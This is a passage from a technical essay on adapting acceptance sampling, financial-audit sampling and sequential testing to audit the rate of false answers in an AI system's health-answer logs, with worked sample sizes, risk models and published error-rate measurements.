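Planning for no deviations makes sense if deviations are rare. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, by Durney, Elder and Glover, found that errors in accounting data were smaller and less frequent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required large American public companies to have their financial controls audited. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because the finding concerns errors in the records and not skipped procedures. The assumption is a poor one for an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time. Such a system fails the 59-answer test 45% of the time,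 although its error rate is a fifth of the tolerable rate.

The firms disagreed about what to do after finding a deviation. Two told Christensen and colleagues that a team could double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations turned up. Another said its teams usually don't do this because they would probably find more deviations. It said they more often change their planned tests of the accounts themselves. Several firms mentioned looking for a second control that would catch the same errors.

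Five of the six firms also allowed haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system while trying not to favour any kind. Only one of the five required a larger sample when auditors used this method. Haphazard selection is a weakness because the formula assumes random draws. If an auditor tends to avoid thick files, 59 clean vouchers don't provide 95% confidence, and a larger sample chosen the same way has the same bias.

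The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, compared the methods of seven large firms in its *Thematic Review* (2023). For a control that operates many times a day, with no deviations planned, the firms required samples of 10 to 60 items, though they seldom used either extreme. Six of the seven had drawn on the AICPA's sampling guide, and one used no statistical model. Sample sizes seem to have changed little since the 2015 survey.

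The FRC also looked at a small number of actual audits. In several of them, the sample-size calculator recorded the selection as random when the team had chosen items haphazardly. All seven firms agreed to consider making random selection the stated preference. A training company writing in *ways to enhance audit sampling*, from the English and Welsh accountancy institute ICAEW, says that in its experience smaller firms rely on controls only to a limited extent, so they may not test controls much.

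The FRC review says auditors interpret a test at 95% confidence to mean a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. That definition would mislead an auditor of text who copied it, because the formula doesn't support it. The share of bad weeks among those that pass depends, as it does under Z1.4, on how often bad weeks occur. If nine weeks in ten had 5% bad answers and the tenth had 1%, about 44% of the weeks that passed a 59-answer test at "95% confidence" would be bad.

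### Two rules that both use 1%

An auditor who tolerates a 1% error rate is stricter than an inspector who sets an AQL of 1%. The auditor wants a system with 1% bad answers to fail nearly always, whereas the inspector wants it to pass nearly always.

| True share of bad answers | Passes with 200 graded, up to 5 bad (AQL 1%) | Passes with 59 graded, none bad (tolerable rate 5%) | Passes with 299 graded, none bad (tolerable rate 1%) |
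|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 94% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 74% | 22% |
| 1% | 98% | 55% | 5% |
| 2% | 79% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 6% | 5% | under 0.1% |

(The 6% for the first plan comes from the binomial formula. The Poisson approximation gave 7%.)

The tolerable rate is the auditor's equivalent of limiting quality and has little in common with the AQL. Readers told that an AI system "met a 1% standard" need to know whether the 1% was a limiting quality or an AQL.

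The Z1.4 plan mainly protects the operator, who has only a 2% chance of failing at the agreed rate of 1% bad answers. The 299-answer test protects users because it almost never passes a week with 2% bad answers, but it fails a system with 0.1% bad answers about a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an operator would need a rate below 0.02%, or fewer than two bad answers in the week's log.

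The middle column helps separate strictness from sample size. A week with 5% bad answers has roughly the same small chance of passing with 59 answers as with 200, so grading the other 141 does almost nothing for users at that rate. The extra grading mainly helps good weeks, raising the chance of passing from 55% to 98% for a week with 1% bad answers. If the operator complains that the small test is unfair, it would be reasonable to ask them to pay for the larger one.

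Financial auditors can tolerate wrong failures because a failed test of controls only leads them to examine more of the account directly. The AICPA guide stresses that a sample is one piece of evidence among many, unlike a market researcher's survey, and the PCAOB cautions against importing risk levels from other fields for the same reason. The same caution applies to using auditors' risk levels in other fields. An audit of health answers may have only the sample as evidence, so a wrong failure could keep a good system from people who would have used it, and no second test would catch a wrong pass.

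Grading more answers and allowing a few bad ones keeps the auditor's strictness while failing fewer good systems. The AICPA guide lists the factors for a 5% risk: 3.00 if the sample may contain no errors, 4.75 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.76 for three. The guide gives them for sampling dollars, but they follow from the Poisson formula and work equally well for answers. Dividing a factor by the tolerable rate gives the approximate sample size, shown here for a tolerable rate of 1%.

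| Bad answers allowed | Answers to grade | Chance that a week with 0.1% bad answers passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 97% |
| 3 | 776 | 99% |

Under all four plans, a week with 1% bad answers passes at most 5% of the time. The third plan looks like the best choice for the health log. It takes about twice as much grading as the first, but it reduces the chance of wrongly failing a week with 0.1% bad answers from about one in four to about one in forty.

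### Sampling dollars, and sampling readers

Counting deviations gives every invoice equal weight, which works for checking whether a stamp is missing but not for judging whether a balance is overstated. To judge a balance, many auditors use monetary unit sampling, which selects individual dollars instead of invoices. Christensen and colleagues found that it was the dominant statistical method among their six firms, although only one firm in seven in the British review stated a preference for it.

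Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $1 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $50,000. That is 5% of the dollars, so the auditor needs to sample about 60 dollars and find no errors. To select them, the auditor divides $50,000 by the factor of 3 to get an interval of $16,667, chooses a random starting dollar within the first interval, and takes every 16,667th dollar after it. The AICPA compares each selected dollar to a hook that pulls up the whole invoice it belongs to. An invoice for $16,667 or more is certain to be selected, and one for $1,667 has a one-in-ten chance. If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor can conclude, at a 5% risk, that the balance isn't overstated by more than $50,000.

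An invoice can also be partly wrong. If the books show $100 and the customer really owes $50, the invoice is 50% wrong, and the auditor assumes that 50% of the interval it represents, or $8,333, is wrong too. Under the guide's method, the auditor multiplies this by 1.75, the difference between 3.00 and 4.75 in the list of factors, and adds the result to the original $50,000. The upper limit on the overstatement is then about $64,600, and the balance fails. A single $50 mistake can make the balance fail because the auditor had planned for no errors. An auditor who expected $10,000 of error in the balance would have started with about 88 selections.

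Firms' calculators give similar sample sizes for this kind of test. The FRC entered the same high-risk case into all seven firms' calculators, with a balance of £31.5 million, a threshold of £1.2 million and no other evidence to rely on. The results ranged from 71 to 79 items. Dividing the balance by the threshold and multiplying by 3 gives 79.

For text, the obvious counterpart of a dollar is a reading, meaning one person reading one answer. If each answer in the running case goes only to the person who asked, every answer has one reading and the sampling doesn't change. But suppose the operator also posts 100 of the week's 10,000 answers on a public help page, where each gets 1,000 readings. The week now has 109,900 readings, and the public answers account for 91% of them. At a tolerable rate of 5% of readings, the sampling interval is about 1,830 readings, and about 55 of the 60 selections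 are public answers. A simple random sample of 60 answers would probably include at most one.

If the selected answers are all true, the auditor can say that probably no more than 5% of the week's readings exposed someone to a falsehood. For a search engine that shows the same generated summary to thousands of people, this seems more useful than knowing what share of distinct summaries are false. The AICPA guide describes a skew in accounting similar to the one in readership, with a few very large items and many small ones.

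The weighted test is very poor at detecting bad private answers, though. If one in ten of them were bad and all the public ones were true, the AI would still pass the weighted test more than half the time, whereas 60 answers drawn at random from the log would almost certainly include a bad one.

The method also needs a reliable count of readings. A company records its invoices in dollars before the auditor arrives, and the auditor can check that they add up to the balance. An AI system's operator can count visits to its own page but not how often people copied an answer into a family chat. Readership keeps growing after the week ends, so an answer with one reading on the day of the audit may have 10,000 a month later.

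The more serious problem is that the number of readings doesn't measure how much harm a false answer does. Ten dollars of overstatement are ten times as bad for the accounts as one, wherever they occur, but a false tip about sleep that 1,000 people read may do less harm than a false insulin dose that one person reads. Under the AICPA guide, auditors should test accounts with a zero balance separately if those accounts matter, since a selected dollar can never fall on one. Similarly, a private answer with a single reading has only about one chance in 1,830 of being selected, so an auditor who weights by readings should draw a second, unweighted sample from the private answers. With the same 5% tolerable error rate and 95% confidence level, that adds 59 answers to grade.

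## Double and sequential sampling plans

If a physician needs 20 minutes to check each health answer, the 200-answer Z1.4 plan takes about 67 hours, even when six of the first 20 answers are bad and the week has already failed. Plans that stop early avoid much of this work, and their guarantee still holds as long as the auditor writes down the stopping rule before grading begins.

### The double plan in Z1.4

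Z1.4 offers a double plan as an alternative to the single one. For the 10,000 health answers at an AQL of 1%, the auditor grades a random sample of 125. The week passes if 2 or fewer are bad and fails if 5 or more are. If 3 or 4 are bad, the auditor grades another 125, and the week passes if the two samples together contain 6 or fewer bad answers.

When 1% of the answers are bad, the auditor expects 1.25 bad ones in the first sample. The Poisson formula gives a 9.3% chance of exactly 3 and a 2.9% chance of exactly 4, so the auditor needs the second sample about 12% of the time. The average number of answers graded before a verdict, called the average sample number, is 125 + 0.122 × 125, or about 140. That saves 60 answers, or 20 hours of the physician's time.

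| True share of bad answers | Average number graded, double plan | Week passes, double plan | Week passes, single plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 128 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 140 | 98% | 98% |
| 2% | 168 | 78% | 79% |
| 3% | 175 | 43% | 45% |
| 4% | 164 | 18% | 19% |
| 5% | 150 | 7% | 7% |

The last two columns nearly agree because the Department of Defense matched the curves of its double plans to those of the single plans as closely as it could. Its curves for average sample size assume that each of the two samples is 0.631 times the size of the single sample, which gives 126 here, compared with the 125 that the standard sets. The average sample size peaks at about 176 answers, when 2.8% of the answers are bad. But each week requires either 125 or 250 answers, unless the auditor stops the second sample at the seventh bad answer, so an operator with a budget for 140 will sometimes run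 out.

Multiple plans extend this idea to as many as seven samples, each a quarter the size of the single sample. For the health log, that means grading 50 answers at a time, up to 350. Multiple plans usually require less grading on average than double plans. The Department of Defense told inspectors to weigh that saving against the administrative difficulty. The difficulty matters when someone has to go back to a warehouse for more valves. Drawing more answers from a log takes almost no effort, although keeping a physician on call costs money.

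The military standard also requires the inspector to draw each sample from the whole lot. An auditor therefore can't grade answers from Monday to Wednesday first and turn to the rest of the week only if the result is close. The easiest solution is to draw 250 answers at the start, shuffle them, and give the physician the first 125.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that allows a verdict after every single item. Suppose a week with 1% bad answers should pass and a week with 5% should fail, with a producer's risk α of 5% and a consumer's risk β of 10%. After each answer, the auditor calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at 5% than at 1%. With d bad answers among n, this likelihood ratio is

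$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.01}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{n-d}$$

Each bad answer multiplies the ratio by 5, and each good one multiplies it by 0.96. The auditor fails the week if the ratio reaches an upper limit A and passes it if the ratio drops to a lower limit B.

The limits A and B follow from the risks α and β. Any run of results that ends in a failure is at least A times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so, over all such runs, the chance of failing a 5% week, 1 − β, is at least A times the chance of failing a 1% week, α. A can therefore be at most (1 − β)/α, which is 18 here, and Wald used that value. The same argument for runs that end in a pass gives B = β/(1 − α), or 0.105.

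Taking logarithms turns the two limits into parallel straight lines on a chart of bad answers against answers graded:

$$\text{pass if } d\le 0.0250\,n-1.36,\qquad \text{fail if } d\ge 0.0250\,n+1.75$$

The slope is $\ln(0.99/0.95)/k$, where $k=\ln 5+\ln(0.99/0.95)=1.651$, and the intercepts are $(\ln B)/k$ and $(\ln A)/k$. An auditor can use a short table instead of drawing the chart.

| Bad answers so far | The week passes once the auditor has graded | The week fails if they all came within the first |
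|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
| 1 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 135 | 9 |
| 3 | 175 | 49 |
| 4 | 215 | 90 |

The fixed plan with the same two risks needs 134 answers and allows 3 bad ones. By exact calculation, Wald's test needs an average of about 85 answers when 1% are bad and 71 when 5% are. Its true producer's risk is about 3%, below the 5% the auditor asked for, because the bad answer that triggers rejection usually pushes the ratio well past the limit of 18.

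The test needs the most answers on average when the error rate lies between the two chosen rates. At an error rate of 2.5%, the average is about 118 answers, still below 134. But in roughly a third of weeks at that rate the test needs more than 134, and there is no upper limit on the number.

An operator learns little about the error rate from a short run, since 55 answers without an error can't rule out a 5% error rate at a 5% risk of being wrong. Auditors can find ready-made sequential plans, indexed by AQL, in a 2005 ISO standard.

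### A trial on annotated text

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, tried these plans on mistakes people had made when labelling text for machine learning. They used two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. In CoNLL 2003, where annotators marked names in sentences, 6.42% of the sentences contained a labelling error. In IMDB, where each text is labelled positive or negative, 2.01% of the labels were wrong.

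The simulation covered 1,000 inspections under each of two settings. The strict setting was meant to pass batches with 1% errors, with a 1% risk of wrongly failing them, and to fail batches with 3% errors, with a 10% risk of wrongly passing them. The relaxed setting used error rates of 2% and 5%, with risks of 5% and 20%. The table gives the average number of items inspected.

| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
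|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan, inspected in full | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double plan, cut short | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, no upper limit | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, with an upper limit | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |

The paper's headline saving of "up to 50%" is relative to confidence intervals. (The row above uses the smaller of the two interval sizes that the paper calculates.) This comparison somewhat favors acceptance sampling, because an interval estimates the error rate and a sampling plan gives only a verdict. A comparison with the single plan seems fairer. On that basis, the sequential test with an upper limit saved 84% of the checks on CoNLL under the strict setting and 32% on IMDB. CoNLL was an easy case because its error rate was more than twice the rate that was supposed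 to fail. IMDB's error rate fell between the strict setting's two rates, and the verdicts there were inconclusive.

Two rows of the table look odd. The full double plan did worse than the single plan every time, although double plans need fewer checks on average according to the military standard. All four of its averages are even whole numbers, which suggests that both samples were always inspected in the simulation, even when the first was enough to reach a decision. The 620 checks for the unlimited sequential test on IMDB are also hard to explain, since Wald's approximation gives about 110 for an error rate of 2%. Neither oddity affects the version Klie and colleagues recommend, the sequential test with an upper limit. It stops at the single plan's sample size and uses that plan's acceptance number, with the two lines moved closer together, an adjustment they describe as an approximation.

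Klie and colleagues also assumed that errors occur independently. Labels within a sentence often depend on each other, so they judged whole sentences in CoNLL. They did not try the plans in a live annotation project. Their simulated inspector looked up each error in a list, which is easier than fact-checking health answers.

### Extending a sample until it passes

At a tolerable rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, an auditor can accept no bad answers in 59, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153, four in 181 or five in 208. Any one of these plans, chosen in advance, passes a week with 5% bad answers no more than 5% of the time. An auditor whose sample has just failed will be tempted to grade a few more answers and use a larger plan, but the 5% limit doesn't cover switching plans after a failure.

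Suppose instead that the auditor starts with 59 answers and moves on to the next plan each time the week fails. A week with 5% bad answers now has six chances to pass, and the binomial formula gives these running totals:

| Answers graded so far | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 | 181 | 208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the week has passed by then | 4.8% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

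The auditor would report "five bad in 208, at a 5% risk" when the real risk was 12.6%. If the number of looks is unlimited, there is no guarantee at all. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive is certain to produce a significant result eventually, even when there is nothing to find.

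Starting again with a fresh sample after a failure is worse. Under the 200-answer plan, a week with 3% bad answers passes 45% of the time at the first attempt, 69% of the time within two attempts and 83% within three. The Department of Defense prevented this in the 1963 edition of its sampling standard by letting a supplier resubmit a failed lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones.

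The two large audit firms that let a team double its sample after a deviation are using a double sampling plan, provided that the team may do so only once. If each sample has 59 items, and the plan permits one deviation in the first and none in the second, the risk of accepting a control that deviates 5% of the time rises from 4.8% with a single sample to 5.6%. Increasing each sample to 61 items brings the risk back under 5%. By contrast, a team that kept adding batches of 59 until one came back clean would have an even chance of accepting the same control within 14 batches.

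The auditor has to set the rule before seeing the results. The same condition applies to the method in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), which certifies that a document search has missed very little. The certificates hold only if the auditor fixes the audit rule before examining any labels.

### Stopping at any time

Some audits can't follow a stopping rule set in advance. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which proposes a test for models that read financial charts, lists the usual reasons why evaluations through a paid interface end early: the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model, or the interim results look decisive. Anytime-valid methods control the error rate no matter when or why the auditor stops.

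A sequential sampling plan works like a series of bets. To test the claim that at least 5% of a week's health answers are bad, the auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim, sizing the bets for a true rate of 1%. Each good answer multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each bad one divides it by 5. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can pass the week's answers once the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of passing them when the claim is true, however often they checked the results along the way.

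This takes 73 clean answers, compared with 59 for a sample fixed in advance. With one bad answer, it takes 113, compared with 93. The auditor can stop at any time, but stopping before reaching $20 means there is no verdict. The extra 14 or 20 answers seem worthwhile for an audit that might lose its funding halfway.

Zhou and colleagues instead use such bets to look for a weak spot, meaning a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of use and on which the system's accuracy falls below a set threshold. The auditor may choose each new case based on all the earlier ones. In one experiment, a language model had extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The threshold was 83%, so a test of average accuracy could have passed the system. The adaptive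 auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In another experiment, with simulated weaknesses in chemistry questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 checks.

Because this auditor looks for hard cases, its results can't give the overall error rate. Passing a system is also slow. The auditor has to set a maximum number of checks for finding a failing group, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before reaching that maximum. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failing group. In their simulations, auditors with fixed sampling strategies often passed systems that had one.

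Clever selection can't reduce the number of checks needed for a pass to very few. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when no documents were missed, an audit able to rule out m missed documents in a pile of N must inspect on the order of N/m documents on average, even if it uses earlier results to choose what to inspect next. If the same reasoning applies to a log of 10,000 answers, ruling out 100 bad ones takes roughly 100 checks or more.

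*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a probability. The method puts the same question to a model repeatedly, because its answers vary, and estimates how often each question produces a given behaviour. If a question gets r bad answers in n attempts, and every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the updated estimate of the rate is a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution. Twenty good answers in a row to a question about insulin would still leave a 34% probability that the model answers it badly more than one time in 20. The sequential version uses these distributions to choose the next question, so that the auditor concentrates attempts where the uncertainty is greatest.

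The auditor can stop whenever the probabilities are precise enough, but those probabilities depend on the starting assumption, and the method doesn't guarantee that bad systems pass at most 5% or 10% of the time. Its results apply to a fixed list of questions, not the week's log, and it assumes that whoever labels the answers is perfectly consistent. It would be better for estimating how reliably a system handles 50 dangerous questions than for deciding whether the week's 10,000 answers pass.

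## How much falsehood to tolerate

Designing a sampling plan requires choosing a tolerable error rate, which no sampling formula can supply. Manufacturers negotiate theirs with buyers. Financial auditors base theirs on their other evidence and on the size of error that would mislead an investor. An auditor of AI health answers has no buyer to negotiate with, little other evidence and no way to add up harm in dollars. A rate of 1% or 5% copied from either field would therefore lack the reasons that justified it there.

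### Critical, major and minor falsehoods

A buyer who wants fewer bad valves can ask for a stricter AQL and pay for it. The Department of Defense recommended no particular AQL, and in the foreword to its 1989 standard it told the writers of military specifications not to require one. The standard's rule that an AQL gives no right to supply defective units applies easily to text. An operator who learns that a system gives a wrong dose has to correct it, even if the week's log has passed inspection.

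The same standard allows a separate AQL for each class of defect. A critical defect is likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or an aircraft from performing its function. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less useful. A minor defect has little effect on use. A unit with several defects belongs to the class of its worst one, so a valve with a dangerous crack and a scratch counts as critical.

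A similar scheme for the 10,000 health answers might look like this. The tolerable rates are illustrative. Under each plan, a week with falsehoods at the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Class | What acting on the claim could do | Example of a falsehood | Tolerable share of answers | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Kill or seriously injure someone | An adult can safely take 10 grams of paracetamol a day (the usual maximum is 4) | 0.01% | 9,500, none bad |
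| Major | Lead to a poor decision about health | Antibiotics shorten a cold | 1% | 630, up to 2 bad |
| Minor | Little or nothing | Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938 (it was 1928) | 5% | 124, up to 2 bad |

Auditing for the critical class means checking nearly the whole log, because 0.01% of 10,000 answers is a single answer. A random sample of n answers includes that one with probability n/10,000, so a 95% chance of finding it requires a sample of 9,500. At 20 minutes an answer, a physician would need about 3,170 hours, compared with 210 for the major class and 41 for the minor.

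Random sampling is the wrong method for that class. Financial auditors examine the riskiest items individually, and an auditor of health answers could do the same by searching the log for every answer that mentions a dose. Grading 400 such answers would take about 133 hours. The search will miss some dangerous answers, such as one that tells a person with chest pain to lie down and wait, so the auditor also needs a list of other dangerous topics to search for.

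The other two classes can share a sample. A physician who reads 630 answers for major falsehoods can note the minor ones too. In a sample of that size, the 5% limit allows up to 22 answers with a minor falsehood.

Falsehoods are harder to classify by severity than defects. The Department of Defense relied on "judgement and experience" to identify critical defects, and engineers can test how a cracked valve behaves under pressure. The severity of a falsehood, though, depends on who reads it. "Grapefruit juice won't affect your tablets" is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone taking certain heart medicines. Auditors could classify each claim by the worst outcome for anyone likely to ask that question, but a large share of statements about medicines would then be critical. Whichever rule they choose, auditors should write it down before grading, because an operator facing a failed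 audit will want to argue that a major falsehood was minor.

### Why auditors can accept 5% or 10%

A tolerable rate of 5% to 10% is less lax than it sounds, because it applies to deviations from controls, which are not necessarily errors in the accounts. In the PCAOB's example, a payment that lacks evidence of approval may still be properly authorised and correctly recorded. A deviation makes the accounts wrong only if the same transaction is also misstated. If 5% of payments lack evidence of approval and one in ten of those is misstated, only 0.5% of payments have both problems.

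A false health answer corresponds to the misstatement, so the auditor's 5% has no such cushion behind it. The closest match to a control deviation is a skipped safeguard. Suppose the operator requires the system to consult a drug reference before it states a dose. An answer given without that check may well be right, so an auditor might reasonably tolerate skipped checks in 5% of answers, but tolerating false doses at the same rate would be far more dangerous.

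The PCAOB also ties the tolerable rate to how much the auditor depends on the sample. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control, and has no other test of it, might choose 5% or less. One who relies on the control less, or who has also questioned staff and watched them work, might choose 10% or more.

### The audit risk model

The PCAOB's sampling standard includes a model of how other evidence changes the risk an auditor can take with a sample. It concerns tests of amounts, not tests of controls:

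$$AR = IR\times CR\times AP\times TD$$

AR is the audit risk, the allowable chance that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement is still in the account after all the auditor's work. Inherent risk, IR, measures how susceptible the account is to such an error if the company has no controls. CR is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it. AP is the chance that the auditor's other procedures then miss it, for instance a comparison of this year's figures with last year's. TD is the chance that the sample misses it too, which is the sampling risk the auditor can allow. Rearranging gives

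$$TD=\frac{AR}{IR\times CR\times AP}$$

Take an audit risk of 5% and the highest inherent risk, 100%. If the auditor thinks the controls would stop a large error half the time, and that the other procedures would miss 30% of the errors that got through, the allowed sampling risk is

$$TD=\frac{0.05}{1\times0.5\times0.3}=0.33$$

If the auditor has no controls to rely on and no other procedures, CR and AP are both 1, and

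$$TD=\frac{0.05}{1\times1\times1}=0.05$$

For the health log at a tolerable rate of 1%, the formula for a clean sample requires 110 answers if the auditor accepts a 33% risk and 299 if the auditor accepts only 5%. Relying on the other evidence to justify the smaller sample saves about 63 hours of a physician's time. But a week with 1% bad answers would pass the 110-answer test one time in three, so the smaller test protects users only if the other evidence is as good as the auditor believes.

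That belief is the weak point. The PCAOB describes CR and AP as matters of judgment and says the model leaves out some factors that affect risk. With CR at 10% and AP at 30%, their product is below 5%, and according to the PCAOB's table, the auditor may not need the sample. It would be reckless to skip the sample on the basis of such judgments in a new field, where nobody has a record of how well they turn out.

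When the model is applied to text, CR is the chance that a week's answers as a whole are still over the limit for falsehood after the safeguards have worked. It is easy to mistake this for the share of false answers that the safeguards miss. If the limit is 1% and a filter cuts every week from 4% bad answers to 2%, the filter has removed half of the false answers, but CR is 100%, not 50%.

The other mistake is to treat checks as independent when they share a weakness. The audit risk model defines AP as the chance of missing errors that the controls have missed. Suppose a second language model reviews the log, and in trials it overlooks 30% of bad weeks. If it learned from mostly the same text as the audited system, it might overlook 80% of the bad weeks that the operator's safeguards let through. With AP at 80%, the allowed sampling risk is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.8), or 12.5%, and the auditor needs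 207 clean answers instead of the 110 needed at 30%.

### Other evidence about an AI system

User complaints are the easiest other evidence to collect, but most users can't report a falsehood they believed. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a Reuters Institute survey about news in 27 markets. Only 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. People may check health advice more carefully than news, but a week without complaints is still very weak evidence of a low error rate.

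A system that declined to answer when its evidence was thin would have something like a preventive control. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news questions led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, found that assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round.

Earlier audits of the same configuration are better evidence, because they measured the same thing in the same way. They lose most of their value when the operator changes the model or users start asking about something new. A second model with web access could check all 10,000 answers, which comes closest to an auditor's analytical procedures. The auditor would first have to measure how often that model misses known falsehoods.

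Until an auditor has such measurements, 5% is the safer choice of sampling risk. The PCAOB gives that figure in a footnote for an auditor who assumes the worst about inherent and control risk and has no other tests aimed at the same question. The same footnote contains the warning about risk levels from other fields, which applies particularly to the 33% because that figure depends on tests that an auditor of text may not have.

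### Materiality without a total

In accounting, an error is material if it would probably change the judgment of someone relying on the accounts. The auditor sets a materiality threshold for the whole company, then uses it to set a tolerable misstatement for each account. This is the most that account could be wrong without making the statements materially wrong when combined with errors in other accounts. At the end, the auditor adds up the errors and compares the total with the company's threshold. If the books overstate what customers owe by $30,000 and inventory by $40,000, the total is $70,000.

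Harm from false health answers has no such common unit. An auditor could invent one by giving a minor falsehood 1 point, a major one 10 and a critical one 1,000. A week with two answers recommending potentially fatal doses would then score 2,000, and so would a week with 200 major falsehoods, such as claims that antibiotics shorten a cold. The operator could offset one potentially fatal dose by correcting 100 answers about colds, even though nobody had agreed that the two were equivalent.

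With separate limits for each class, a good result in one can't offset a bad result in another. The Department of Defense also allowed an AQL for a group of defects in addition to the individual AQLs. For the health log, that could mean 1% for major falsehoods and 5% for major and minor falsehoods combined, so that the operator can't reach the limit in both classes at once.

Some of the reasoning behind materiality still works for text. A usable test is to count an error as major if it would change somebody's decision and minor if it wouldn't. The wrong date for penicillin wouldn't change what a reader does, but the claim about antibiotics may lead them to ask for a prescription. Auditors also have to consider the nature and cause of errors, not only their size. If ten false answers all come from one outdated dosing table, every other answer that used the table needs checking, whereas ten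 unrelated errors don't call for such a check even though the error rate is the same.

The PCAOB also has auditors set a lower limit for the part of an account they sample than for the whole, to allow for errors in the rest. Suppose the limit is 100 bad answers in 10,000, and the physician can't judge 1,000 of them because the operator deleted the photographs that users attached. If the auditor assumes that 3% of those 1,000 are bad, they account for 30 of the 100 bad answers allowed. The remaining 9,000 can contain at most 70, a rate of 0.78%, and the clean sample the auditor needs grows from 299 answers to 384.

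### Measured rates of falsehood

The audit is useful only if its limit on falsehood is fairly close to the rates that systems achieve, since otherwise they would all fail or all pass. Published measurements give a rough idea of those rates, although they count different things and none covers ordinary health questions.

For the EBU and BBC study, which used a published method, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

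The figure closest to a falsehood rate is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, which includes misquotation. The 45% also counts answers with other problems. Sourcing was the largest contributor, at 31%, and an answer can have a bad citation and still be true. The four assistants were close together on accuracy, between 18% and 22%. Some of the errors were plain, such as three assistants naming Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

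In the study, the share of answers with a problem also depends heavily on where the line between classes falls, rising from 45% to 81% when the journalists' "some issues" rating is included. The graders also had an interest in the outcome, since they worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and each question asked the assistant to draw on the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. That interest could affect close calls, though the pope error is false regardless.

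These figures are old. The ChatGPT version in the study ran on GPT-4o, and in the BBC's own data the share of answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% to 25% in about six months. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No successor study seems to have appeared, and the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

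OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access counted the errors per claim and per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, describes the same test and reports a significant improvement over the previous model.

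In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI also counted how often the model repeated the specific error a user had complained about, which is a sensible test of whether a known fault remains.

OpenAI warns that these prompts are deliberately hard and that the rates on them don't reflect ordinary use. The reductions are probably real, but an auditor can't use them to set a limit, because a 60% reduction could take a model's rate from 10% to 4% or from 2% to 0.8%.

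The best available absolute error rates on more ordinary prompts are second-hand and are for an older model, GPT-5.2. AIgazine, citing OpenAI's material, reports that the model made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time and that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The prompts were meant to mirror real ChatGPT conversations.

| Measurement | Prompts | Unit | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
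| EBU and BBC, four assistants | 30 news questions from audiences | Answer | Journalists | 20% with a significant accuracy problem |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, as reported by AIgazine | Meant to mirror real conversations | Claim and answer | Language model with web access | 0.8% of claims, 5.8% of answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Three deliberately hard sets | Claim and answer | Language model with web access | About 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant |

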